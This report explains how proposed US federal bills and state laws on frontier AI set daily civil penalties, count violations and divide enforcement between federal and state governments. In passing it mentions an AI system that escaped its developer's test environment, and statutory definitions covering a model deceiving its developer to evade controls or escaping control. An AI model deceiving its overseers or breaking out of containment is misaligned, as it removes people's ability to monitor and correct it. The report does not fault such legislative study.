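# Daily civil penalties for frontier AI developers: deterrence and proportionality in proposed US bills

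## Civil penalties and the US frontier AI bills

Several bills before the US Congress would let the government fine developers of the most powerful AI models for each day they break a safety rule. The maximum is usually $1 million per violation per day. The bills define these "frontier developers" as companies that train an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power, which is 10^26 operations in the main federal bills. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known American examples. Congress has not passed any of these bills, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that impose similar duties and include fines.

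### What a civil penalty is

A civil penalty is money that a government collects for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction or proof that the breach harmed anyone. Government lawyers have to show that the rule applied to a company and that the company broke it, normally to the civil standard of proof (more likely than not). The money usually goes to the treasury. US agencies have long used civil penalties against factories that exceed their pollution permits and companies that file late with financial regulators.

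Suppose an intruder copies a developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The law gives the developer 15 days to report the theft, but the developer reports it on day 60. Nobody gets hurt in the meantime.

Damages would not help here because they compensate a victim, who has to prove a loss and prove that the defendant caused it, and so far there is no victim. A criminal fine would need a conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and usually proof of a guilty state of mind. An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, could have forced the company to file on day 30, but it would not penalize the delay up to then. Taking away a licence would be the harshest response, since it can close a business, but American developers do not need a licence to train or release a model. A civil penalty fits the case because the government has to prove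 only the breach itself, the missing report.

The AI bills combine these tools. One House draft would let federal and state attorneys general seek injunctions as well as fines. Another bill would make it a crime to willfully defy certain government orders.

The maximum penalty for the late report depends on whether the law counts each day of delay as a separate violation. If the law allows up to $1 million per violation and counts the delay as one violation, the company in the example risks up to $1 million whether it files one day late or 45. If each day counts separately, the maximum for 45 days is $45 million. This second design is called a daily penalty, and it is meant to keep pressure on the company until it complies.

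Drafters also choose whether to set a maximum or a minimum penalty. A penalty of "not more than $1 million" lets a judge impose $10,000, while "not less than" prevents the judge from going below the stated amount. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* summarizes a bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that sets a minimum of $100,000 for each day a model stays available in breach of the rules. Forty-five days in breach would cost the company at least $4.5 million. The $1 million figure in most of the federal proposals is a maximum, so it gives the worst case for the company and does not predict what a court would order.

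### What the bills ask of developers

Most of the duties concern the safety framework, a document in which a company states what level of risk it would treat as catastrophic, how it tests for that risk, how it protects its model weights from theft, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Leading developers already publish such documents voluntarily. The bills would make them compulsory and, more importantly, make it a civil violation for a company to depart from its own framework.

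The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, has the most developed version of this scheme. Its duties grow with the size of the company, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lays out:

- Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, covering the model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments. It would also have to report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Department of Commerce.
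- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would in addition have to retain an independent verification organization, a licensed outside body that assesses whether the company's safety measures are adequate.

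An auditor checks whether the company did what it promised, while the verification organization judges whether those promises are good enough. The bill's standard for that judgment is loose. The safety measures must be adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The list covers help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The incidents that companies must report include some that fall well short of catastrophe, such as theft of model weights. Companies must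 also report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a planned test and points to a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would last 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. The developer could contest it in a hearing and then in court. Defying the order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

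Other bills rely less on the company's own paperwork and more on government testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would put advanced systems through a Department of Energy evaluation program and bar developers who do not take part from deploying them. Warner's bill would require developers to register their models and give the weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk.

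### Why the fines attach to duties

Nearly everything on these lists is a precaution. A company could owe millions of dollars for failing to file a report on a model that never hurt anyone, and the sponsors intend this.

This is partly because a fine that follows a catastrophe arrives too late to prevent it, and a company that has caused a large enough one may be unable to pay. Tying a particular death to a particular model could also take years of litigation, while anyone can check whether a report arrived by its deadline. The government also depends on the reports for everything else it might do, since the Secretary of Commerce can hardly suspend a dangerous model that nobody has told the department about. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsors the FRONTIER Act, made this argument when it was introduced. An AI system had just broken out of its developer's test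 environment, and Houchin called that "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors," in a statement that the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte published in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

Under this approach, a company can file everything on time and still build something dangerous. If the law mainly punishes a developer for breaking its own framework, the developer has a reason to write a modest one. Supporters and critics of the current bills divide largely over how much this weakness matters. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and allied groups, including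 Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, want more than transparency. In a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding standards set by the government rather than AI companies.

The FRONTIER Act partly adopts the second camp's approach. The Commerce official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not write an empty one. But the verification organization's opinion would have limited force. According to the summary from Trahan's office, a very large developer must hire the organization and open its records to it. The summary describes no automatic fine for a poor verdict. A finding of imminent catastrophic risk would trigger a referral to the Secretary within 72 hours, which could lead to an emergency order.

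### Where the bills stand

The states moved first. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 was still unsigned in June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three, but AEI counted it as enacted by October. All three require safety frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois's also requires outside audits. The laws are fairly mild. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a pattern through June 2026 in which the strictest state proposals failed, while those that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

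Congress has introduced many more AI bills than it has enacted. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of federal AI legislation, listed only one enacted statute at the start of August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. That law deals with intimate images published without consent, not frontier safety.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It has not become law. The next major text came from the House in early June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The package ranged from frontier safety to workforce training and would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Members circulate discussion drafts for comment, and the drafts have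 no formal standing. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has formally introduced this one.

The June draft's frontier chapter survived in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with the backing of three Republicans and three Democrats. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies the bill as H.R. 9925. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft would have required outside verification of every large developer every six months. The July bill keeps verification for the very large developers and requires a yearly compliance audit for the rest. Like the draft, it would override parts of the state laws. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, called it "not perfect" and a first step.

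In September 2026, the Senate's busiest month for frontier AI bills, Warner and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, put forward a bill separate from Warner's earlier one. Schatz argued that Congress should write the rules before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, 2026). Like the earlier bill, it has not become law.

More attention went to private talks among the Republican majority leader, John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that they were discussing a "duty of care", an obligation to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government would also be able to block the release of models it deemed unsafe, and companies could challenge its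 decision in federal court. Another idea under discussion would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

A company could violate a duty of care by designing a model carelessly, even if it filed every report on time. Such a duty would answer the complaint about paper compliance, but careless design would be much harder to prove than a missed deadline. It would also be harder to date, which matters if the fine accrues daily.

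On September 10, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bill as early as the following week. By September 29, the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

After the election, House members again took the lead. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service, which redistributes press releases. The same day Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. Like the FRONTIER Act, it includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The clearest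 difference concerns the states. Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer said the three were still taking comments on the wording.

Any bill that the current Congress has not passed lapses when the new one begins on January 3, 2027. To continue with H.R. 9925, S. 2938 and the Warner bills, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under new numbers, and they can rewrite the penalties when they do. The two House groups are the most likely to have a bill ready early in the new session. Both plan to keep civil penalties, though neither had published its full new text by the end of November.

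## What each bill and state law would charge

Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill, S. 2938, would set a minimum penalty of $1 million for each day of a violation, whereas Obernolte and Trahan's House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make that amount the maximum. A company in violation for thirty days would owe at least $30 million under the Senate bill. Under the House bill, a judge could choose any sum up to $30 million, including a very small one.

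The FRONTIER Act rows in the table follow the text Obernolte introduced in July 2026. The revision Trahan announced in November may change them.

| Bill or law | What triggers the penalty | Amount | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, section 4(c) | Staying out of the federal testing program, or deploying a model without taking part | At least $1 million per day | Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a model above 10^26 operations |
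| FRONTIER Act, section 4(j) | Breach of a transparency or reporting duty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | All frontier developers |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5(p) | Breach of a verification duty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Very large developers |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(k)(6) | Operating unregistered, registering false information or not paying the fee | $10,000 per day, fixed | Large and very large developers |
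| FRONTIER Act, section 8(m)(1) | Breach of an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation per day | The developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8(m)(3) | Willful breach of an emergency order | Criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to 10 years in prison, or both | Any person |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Breach of a safety, reporting or audit duty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million |
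| S. 5061 (Warner) | Withholding a model from the National Security Agency | At least $100,000 per day | Providers of models that meet a capability test |
| Schatz-Warner bill | Breach of the bill's requirements | Up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to a press report | Developers of advanced AI |
| California SB 53 | Missing or false documents, unreported incidents, breach of the company's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers |
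| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Large frontier developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, plus audits | Up to $3 million for later violations | Large frontier developers |

### The Hawley-Blumenthal minimum

Under Section 4(c) of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), anyone who breaks the bill's rules "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation." A developer can break them by staying out of the Department of Energy's testing program or by refusing to give the Secretary of Energy the materials the program needs, which can include source code, training data and model weights.

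The clause sets a minimum of $1 million a day but no maximum, and it gives a judge no guidance on choosing a figure above the minimum. A government lawyer could ask for $1 million or $50 million a day with equal support in the text. The bill's main constitutional weakness is that a judge cannot go below the minimum for a minor breach. A developer that hands over nine of ten requested files and disputes the tenth would face the same $1 million daily minimum as one that refuses all cooperation.

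S. 2938 also covers smaller developers than the other federal proposals do. It has no revenue threshold, and its definition of a developer includes a person who "substantially modifies" a system trained with more than 10^26 operations. A university laboratory that heavily retrained a downloadable model of that size would seem to qualify, even if it spent a tiny fraction of what the original developer did. The Secretary could propose a narrower definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

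The bill does not assign anyone to collect the fine, mention the Attorney General, or state whether the fine is civil or criminal. Under section 2461 of title 28 of the US Code, the government may sue to recover a civil fine when Congress has not specified how to recover it, so the Justice Department could probably bring a civil action. But the bill's phrase "shall be fined" is the usual wording in federal criminal law, so a defendant could argue for the protections of a criminal trial, which could delay a ruling on the amount by months.

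The ban on deployment may hurt a company that has just spent billions on a model more than the fine of $1 million a day, because the company could not sell access to the model. However, the bill has no clause on injunctions and gives the states no role. The testing program would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, leaving developers with no program to take part in.

### The four levels of the FRONTIER Act

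The penalties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) range from a fixed $10,000 a day for a registration failure to prison for willfully defying an emergency order. Most violations would carry a penalty between these two, up to a maximum of $1 million.

Section 4(j) applies that maximum to every duty in the bill's transparency chapter. One duty is to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The chapter also requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so skipping a test promised in the framework carries the same maximum penalty as never publishing a framework.

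The size thresholds are lower than they look because the bill adds up revenue over the preceding 36 months and includes affiliates' revenue. A company that took in $1.7 billion a year would pass the $5 billion revenue test for a "very large" developer, but to qualify it would also need to have spent $10 billion on AI development over the same period.

Section 5(p) sets a second $1 million maximum penalty, for very large developers that breach the verification chapter. These developers would have to hire a verification organization, open their records to it, respond to its reports on time, and publish redacted versions of the reports. After a critical report, the company would have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the organization would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The government would receive the opinion, but no clause fines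 the company for an inadequate answer.

The list of punishable breaches in section 5(p) also appears to contain a lettering mistake. It includes subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and imposes no duty on developers, but omits subsection (l), which requires companies to keep their assessment records for five years. As written, a developer that destroyed those records would not owe a daily penalty. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance, but an order would be of little use after the records were destroyed.

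The verification organizations may not knowingly misrepresent anything material in a report, but the penalty clause covers only developers. An organization that lied would lose its license. It would otherwise be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

The $10,000 penalty applies to a simpler duty. Large developers would have to file an annual statement identifying their owners, offices and contact people, and pay a fee. Section 4(k)(6) sets the penalty for not doing so at a fixed $10,000 per day. But this duty is in the same chapter as the incident reports, and section 4(j) allows up to $1 million for any violation of that chapter, so the government could argue that both clauses apply. Courts usually prefer the more specific provision when two overlap, so the lower figure would probably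 govern, but one extra sentence in the bill would make clear which penalty applies.

An emergency order, which carries a maximum penalty of $10 million a day, must include a timeline for compliance, so the company knows when it will be in breach. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows about the order and acts together with them. A cloud provider that kept running a suspended model at the developer's request could be liable. Unless the Secretary of Commerce decides otherwise, the restrictions also cover fine-tuned or compressed versions of the model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This prevents a developer from avoiding the order by releasing the same model under a new name.

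A person who willfully violates an emergency order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. The criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation is a tenth of the civil maximum, and the rule that counts each day as a separate violation applies only to the civil penalty. General federal sentencing law can raise a criminal fine to twice what the offender gained or others lost, so the actual maximum may be higher than $1 million. The criminal clause probably matters most to executives and engineers, because a company can pay an employee's fine but can't serve the prison sentence for them.

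The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The two bills would conflict if neither referred to the other, because the FRONTIER Act makes its own emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to the section on those orders.

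### Fault and the choice of an amount

Most of the civil penalties apply regardless of fault, but the FRONTIER Act makes an exception for false statements in transparency reports. These are violations only if the developer made them knowingly, and the bill excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. The clause on the report that a very large developer files after an outside assessment omits the word "knowingly," so an honest but material error there could cost up to $1 million a day. The registration clause also penalizes false information whether or not the company knew it was false. The bill has no such rule for the confidential incident reports, although one would expect it to if the sponsors wanted stricter liability for documents that go to the government.

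Congress could instead set higher penalties for knowing violations than for negligent ones. Warner did this in a data center bill he released in the same July package as S. 5061. Its maximums are $50,000 a day for negligent reporting failures and $100,000 a day for knowing ones, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The frontier AI proposals mostly use one maximum for both, apart from the criminal clause on emergency orders.

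A judge would still consider fault when setting the amount of a penalty. Federal penalty statutes often list factors for the court to weigh, such as the gravity of the violation or the defendant's history, but the FRONTIER Act's penalty clauses contain no such list. In *United States v. Reader's Digest Association* (1981), a federal appeals court reviewed penalties for violating a Federal Trade Commission order under a statute that also lacked a list and set only a maximum. The court considered the company's good or bad faith, the injury to the public, the company's ability to pay, the need to take away what it had gained, and the need to vindicate the agency's authority.

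A court would probably reason similarly under the FRONTIER Act. That reasoning gives a careless but honest developer decent arguments for a small fine, but it also means two judges could set very different fines for the same late report. Under S. 2938, the same arguments could only affect how far above $1 million a day the court set the fine.

### Court orders and the role of the states

Besides civil penalties, the US Attorney General could seek an injunction under either of the FRONTIER Act's $1 million clauses. If a large developer refused to hire an auditor, the government could seek penalties for the days already passed and a court order to hire one. A company that ignored the order would be in contempt of court, and a judge could impose further fines and, in extreme cases, jail the people responsible.

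A plaintiff who wants an injunction ordinarily has to show that money cannot repair the harm and that other legal remedies are inadequate. The FRONTIER Act would remove both requirements for emergency orders. If the government showed that someone had violated an order or was about to, the court would have to issue an injunction or a similar order. Only the US Attorney General could bring such a case, and only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The company would have to file a separate lawsuit to dispute whether a final emergency order was valid, a restriction that critics of the bill can attack on constitutional grounds.

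State attorneys general could enforce everything except the emergency orders, suing for the same penalties and injunctions as the federal government. To do so, a state would first have to opt in to receive the companies' confidential reports, under rules that the Department of Commerce would write.

Federal cases take priority over state ones, however. A state must send its complaint to the US Attorney General before filing, or at the same time if earlier notice is not feasible, and the Attorney General may join the case. If the federal government has already sued a developer over a violation, no state may start its own case over that violation. If the state sued first, its case pauses when the federal government sues and resumes only if the court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits.

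If the Justice Department does nothing about a missing report, California's attorney general can act. But if an administration wants to protect a company, federal lawyers could file their own case, pause the state's lawsuit and settle for a small sum. If the court made that settlement binding, it would end the state's lawsuit.

The opposite problem is also possible, because the penalty clauses do not stop several states from suing over the same violation while the federal government stays out. With fifty potential plaintiffs, it matters that the bill does not state whether the $1 million daily maximum applies to each lawsuit or to all of them together. It is also unclear whether a state that won would keep the money or pass it to the US Treasury.

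A person injured by a model could not sue for any of these penalties. The FRONTIER Act leaves generally applicable state laws in place, so a victim could still bring an ordinary claim for damages, though such claims are hard to prove. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that in October 2026 a House Democrat floated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The same day, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, unveiled a framework for federal rules on catastrophic AI risks.

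### The June draft and the other Senate bills

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act used the same rate as its successor. Developers would have owed up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety requirements, failing to comply with audits, or misrepresenting material facts, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act kept that penalty and applied it to more conduct. The draft gave developers 15 days to report most safety incidents. The July bill gives them 72 hours, so the daily penalty could start 12 days sooner. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft's definition of an incident did not cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. The draft also exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less. The July bill covers such deception and applies the basic reporting duties regardless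 of revenue. It also adds a registration duty similar to requirements in New York and Illinois.

The June draft would have barred AI companies from retaliating against employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI laws, and would have given those employees a legal remedy. The later FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. This could make its fines harder to enforce, because a regulator may learn of an unreported incident only from someone inside the company.

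Warner's S. 5061 penalizes violations of fewer obligations, and at a lower daily rate. The bill text published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Unlike a computing threshold, this definition does not go out of date. But it makes it harder for developers to tell whether they are covered, and a developer that wrongly decides it is not faces a penalty of at least $100,000 a day.

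Before enforcing the bill, the Attorney General would have to notify the company and give it seven days to comply, according to King & Spalding. The National Security Agency could test the model but not veto its release, and the developer could ignore the agency's advice. The fine would continue while the model remains available without the guidance that the testing produces. A company that handed over its model late might therefore keep paying until the agency finished testing, and the company does not control how long that takes. The bill has no rule for tests that take longer than the planned 21 days.

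The other Warner bill, which Schatz and Warner introduced on September 24, would create an AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce. Grube reported that the two senators and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, later tried to force a vote on it. The best available figure for its penalties calls for some caution because it comes from a trade news site rather than the bill itself, and the site states it inconsistently. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the maximum as $250,000 "per violation, per day" in one place and $250,000 a day in another. A company with four separate breaches would face up to $1 million a day under the first version and up to $250,000 a day under the second.

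The Senate leadership's talks had produced no bill text, and so no penalty figure, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described them in mid-September. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, would go well beyond fines. His office describes a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has set rules.

### State maximums and the New York reduction

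The three state laws set a maximum for each violation and have no express daily penalty. In California, SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That is the only factor the statute gives a judge to weigh, while the FRONTIER Act doesn't provide any. Only the state attorney general may sue under SB 53, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the fines.

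New York and Illinois charge more for repeat violations, up to $3 million. The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An earlier version had tied the penalty to the cost of the computing power used in training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendment cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. It also dropped a ban on deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, making the law much more like California's.

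The reduction went beyond the dollar amounts. Under the deployment ban, a company could have been fined $30 million for releasing a dangerous model. The remaining fines, like those in the federal bills, are mainly for paperwork violations and broken commitments.

For a long delay, the federal maximum is almost certainly higher than the states'. It is $1 million a day for each violation, so a company with three separate breaches could face up to $3 million a day, while a state court might treat a report that is two months late as one violation and limit the penalty to $1 million. For a breach that lasts a single day, the federal maximum is the same as California's and lower than what New York or Illinois could charge a repeat offender. The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that the June draft might be less stringent than the state laws, because they do not clearly limit a continuing violation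 to $1 million a day and a state could perhaps enforce several violations on the same day. That is hard to reconcile with the federal wording, which applies the daily maximum to each violation separately.

If the FRONTIER Act passed, companies would probably not face both federal and state penalties. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. A state could argue that the word "new" exempts its existing law, but the sponsors clearly intend the bar to cover existing laws, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. California has enacted two more laws on audits and independent safety assessments, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks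 fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

Supporters of a single national rule object to the cost of dealing with many regulators. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework must replace state rules to do any good, and calls a patchwork of laws costly and confusing. But the FRONTIER Act would not simply weaken states' power to penalize developers. California's attorney general would lose the power to seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but could opt in to seeking one of up to $1 million per violation per day until the US Attorney General decided to bring the case instead.

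## How violations and days are counted

If a thief copies the weights of three AI models in one break-in and the developer reports it to the Commerce Department 27 days late, the maximum penalty under the FRONTIER Act depends on how a court counts violations. It would be $1 million if the court treats the late report as one completed violation, $27 million if each day of delay counts, and $81 million if the court also treats each model as a separate incident. The counting method could therefore raise the maximum by a factor of 81, while doubling the daily rate would only double it.

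The calculation itself is simple:

Total maximum = daily amount × days × number of separate violations

If a company's violations last for different periods, the government adds up the days of each. For example, a company with one report 10 days late and another 30 days late faces a maximum penalty of $40 million.

Under the U.S. House bill, "each day during which a violation continues constitutes a separate violation." The bill does not define when a violation continues, when its first day begins, or whether one failure that affects three models is one violation or three. Judges have faced these questions for decades under older laws, mostly on antitrust, advertising and water pollution.

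### What makes a violation continue

In 1962 the Continental Baking Company settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. The settlement order barred the company from acquiring other bakeries for ten years without permission. The company broke the order, and the government sued for $1,000 a day. The law allowed up to $5,000 per violation and counted each day of a "continuing failure or neglect to obey" as a separate violation. The trial judge ruled that each violation ended when the company bought the assets, and imposed a single $5,000 penalty for each of two purchases.

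The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling 5–4 in *United States v. ITT Continental Baking Co.* (1975). The majority read "acquiring" to include keeping what the company had bought, so the violation lasted until it sold the assets. The majority also considered the violations Congress had in mind when it wrote the daily penalty, such as a price-fixing conspiracy or a billboard left standing in defiance of an order against false advertising. In these examples, it found, the harm to the public and the benefit to the violator continue and grow over time, and the violator could end the effects. Where these features are missing, the majority wrote, a daily penalty would probably deter no better than a single one, and letting the days add up would be unfair.

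The four dissenters thought the order banned buying bakeries but not holding them. A great deal of money therefore depended on how one verb was read. The FRONTIER Act uses many verbs, requiring developers to "publish," "retain" and "submit" things and forbidding them to "make" certain statements.

### Four cases under the FRONTIER Act

The table applies the bill's rates to four breaches. The middle columns assume one violation at a time.

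| Breach | Maximum if it counts once | Maximum if each day counts | Does it continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework published 200 days late | $1 million | $200 million | Clearly |
| Incident report due in 72 hours, filed on day 30 | $1 million | $27 million | Very probably |
| One false statement in a transparency report that stays online for 200 days | $1 million | $200 million | Arguable |
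| Emergency order ignored for 45 days | $10 million | $450 million | Clearly |
| The same, then a final order ignored for 90 days | $20 million | $1.35 billion | Clearly |

A late framework shares both features of the bakery case, since the public lacks the document until the company publishes it, and the company could do so on any day. The deadline is one year after the bill becomes law or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Because the bill measures a company's size on the first day of each month, a dispute over whether it qualified in March or April could move the deadline by a month and the maximum penalty by about $30 million.

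Publishing a framework stops the count of days only if the document meets the bill's requirements. If a company posts two vague pages on day 50, a court could later find that its violation ran to day 200. The total could also exceed $200 million. A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish its framework, so if it has none, the government could allege four violations, with a maximum penalty of $800 million. A judge might well refuse to count four violations, since all four failures come from the same missing document.

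For incident reports, the most likely dispute is over when the 72 hours begin. They begin when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, whether or not anyone at the company believes it. If the first suspicious log entry met that standard, a report filed on day 30 is 27 days late. If the company had enough evidence only on day 20, after an investigation, the same report is seven days late and the maximum penalty falls to $7 million.

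The company could also argue that it broke the rule only once, when the 72 hours ran out. Continental Baking lost a similar argument. A developer that had already shut out the intruder would have a somewhat better argument, because it could say the harm was no longer growing. The government would reply that, without a report, officials could not check whether the danger was over. The ordinary meaning of "continues" also favors the government. If the developer also missed the 24-hour deadline for warning law enforcement of an imminent danger, and told nobody until day 30, the maximum penalty would be $56 million, for 27 days of the first violation and 29 of the second.

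The false statement is the hardest of the four. A developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" in a transparency report, which sounds like a single act, but the same sentence of the bill also forbids the developer to "convey a false impression," which a report on a public website arguably does every day. The billboard in the bakery case is a close parallel, since it stays up until its owner takes it down. The parallel is weaker for a false statement in the confidential report that a very large developer sends to the Commerce Department after an outside assessment, because the developer submits that report once.

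Many violations of a company's own framework raise the same difficulty. A developer that promises to test a model for bioweapons risk before release, but skips the test, breaks its promise on release day. The government could argue that the violation continues while the untested model stays available, since the developer could withdraw the model or run the test late. The developer could respond that a late test wouldn't fulfill a promise to test before release. The bill is unclear on this point, although such violations may be among the most common if it becomes law.

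Days of violation are easier to count under an emergency order. The first depends on the order's timeline for compliance. If the company has five days to shut the model down, the first violation comes on day six, and the maximum penalty for ignoring a 45-day order falls from $450 million to $400 million. The Secretary of Commerce can replace this provisional order with a 90-day final one, which could add up to $900 million in penalties. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time after making a new finding.

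The total of $1.35 billion assumes that the Secretary waits until the provisional order is about to lapse before issuing the final order. If no one asks for a hearing and the final order comes on day 20, the two orders last a combined 110 days, and the maximum is $1.1 billion. A court challenge does not stop the count of days unless a judge suspends the order. A cloud provider bound by the order would incur penalties of up to $450 million for the first 45 days, in addition to the developer's.

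The government might also notice a violation and say nothing while the daily penalties accumulate. The trial judge in the bakery case thought it would be unreasonable for the FTC to do this knowingly, but the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide the question. The FRONTIER Act does not require a warning before ordinary daily penalties begin. A company that had no warning could ask the judge for a smaller penalty, but the bill's text would not exclude the unwarned days from the maximum.

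### When one failure counts several times

When a failure affects three models, the number of violations depends on which duty was breached. The safety framework is one document that covers all of a developer's models, so a missing framework is most naturally counted as one violation. A transparency report covers a particular model, so a company that releases three models without reports commits three violations. The break-in at the start of this section could be counted either way. The bill defines an incident as unauthorized access to the weights "of a frontier model," in the singular, which helps the government argue for three incidents. The company would answer that one intrusion requires only one report.

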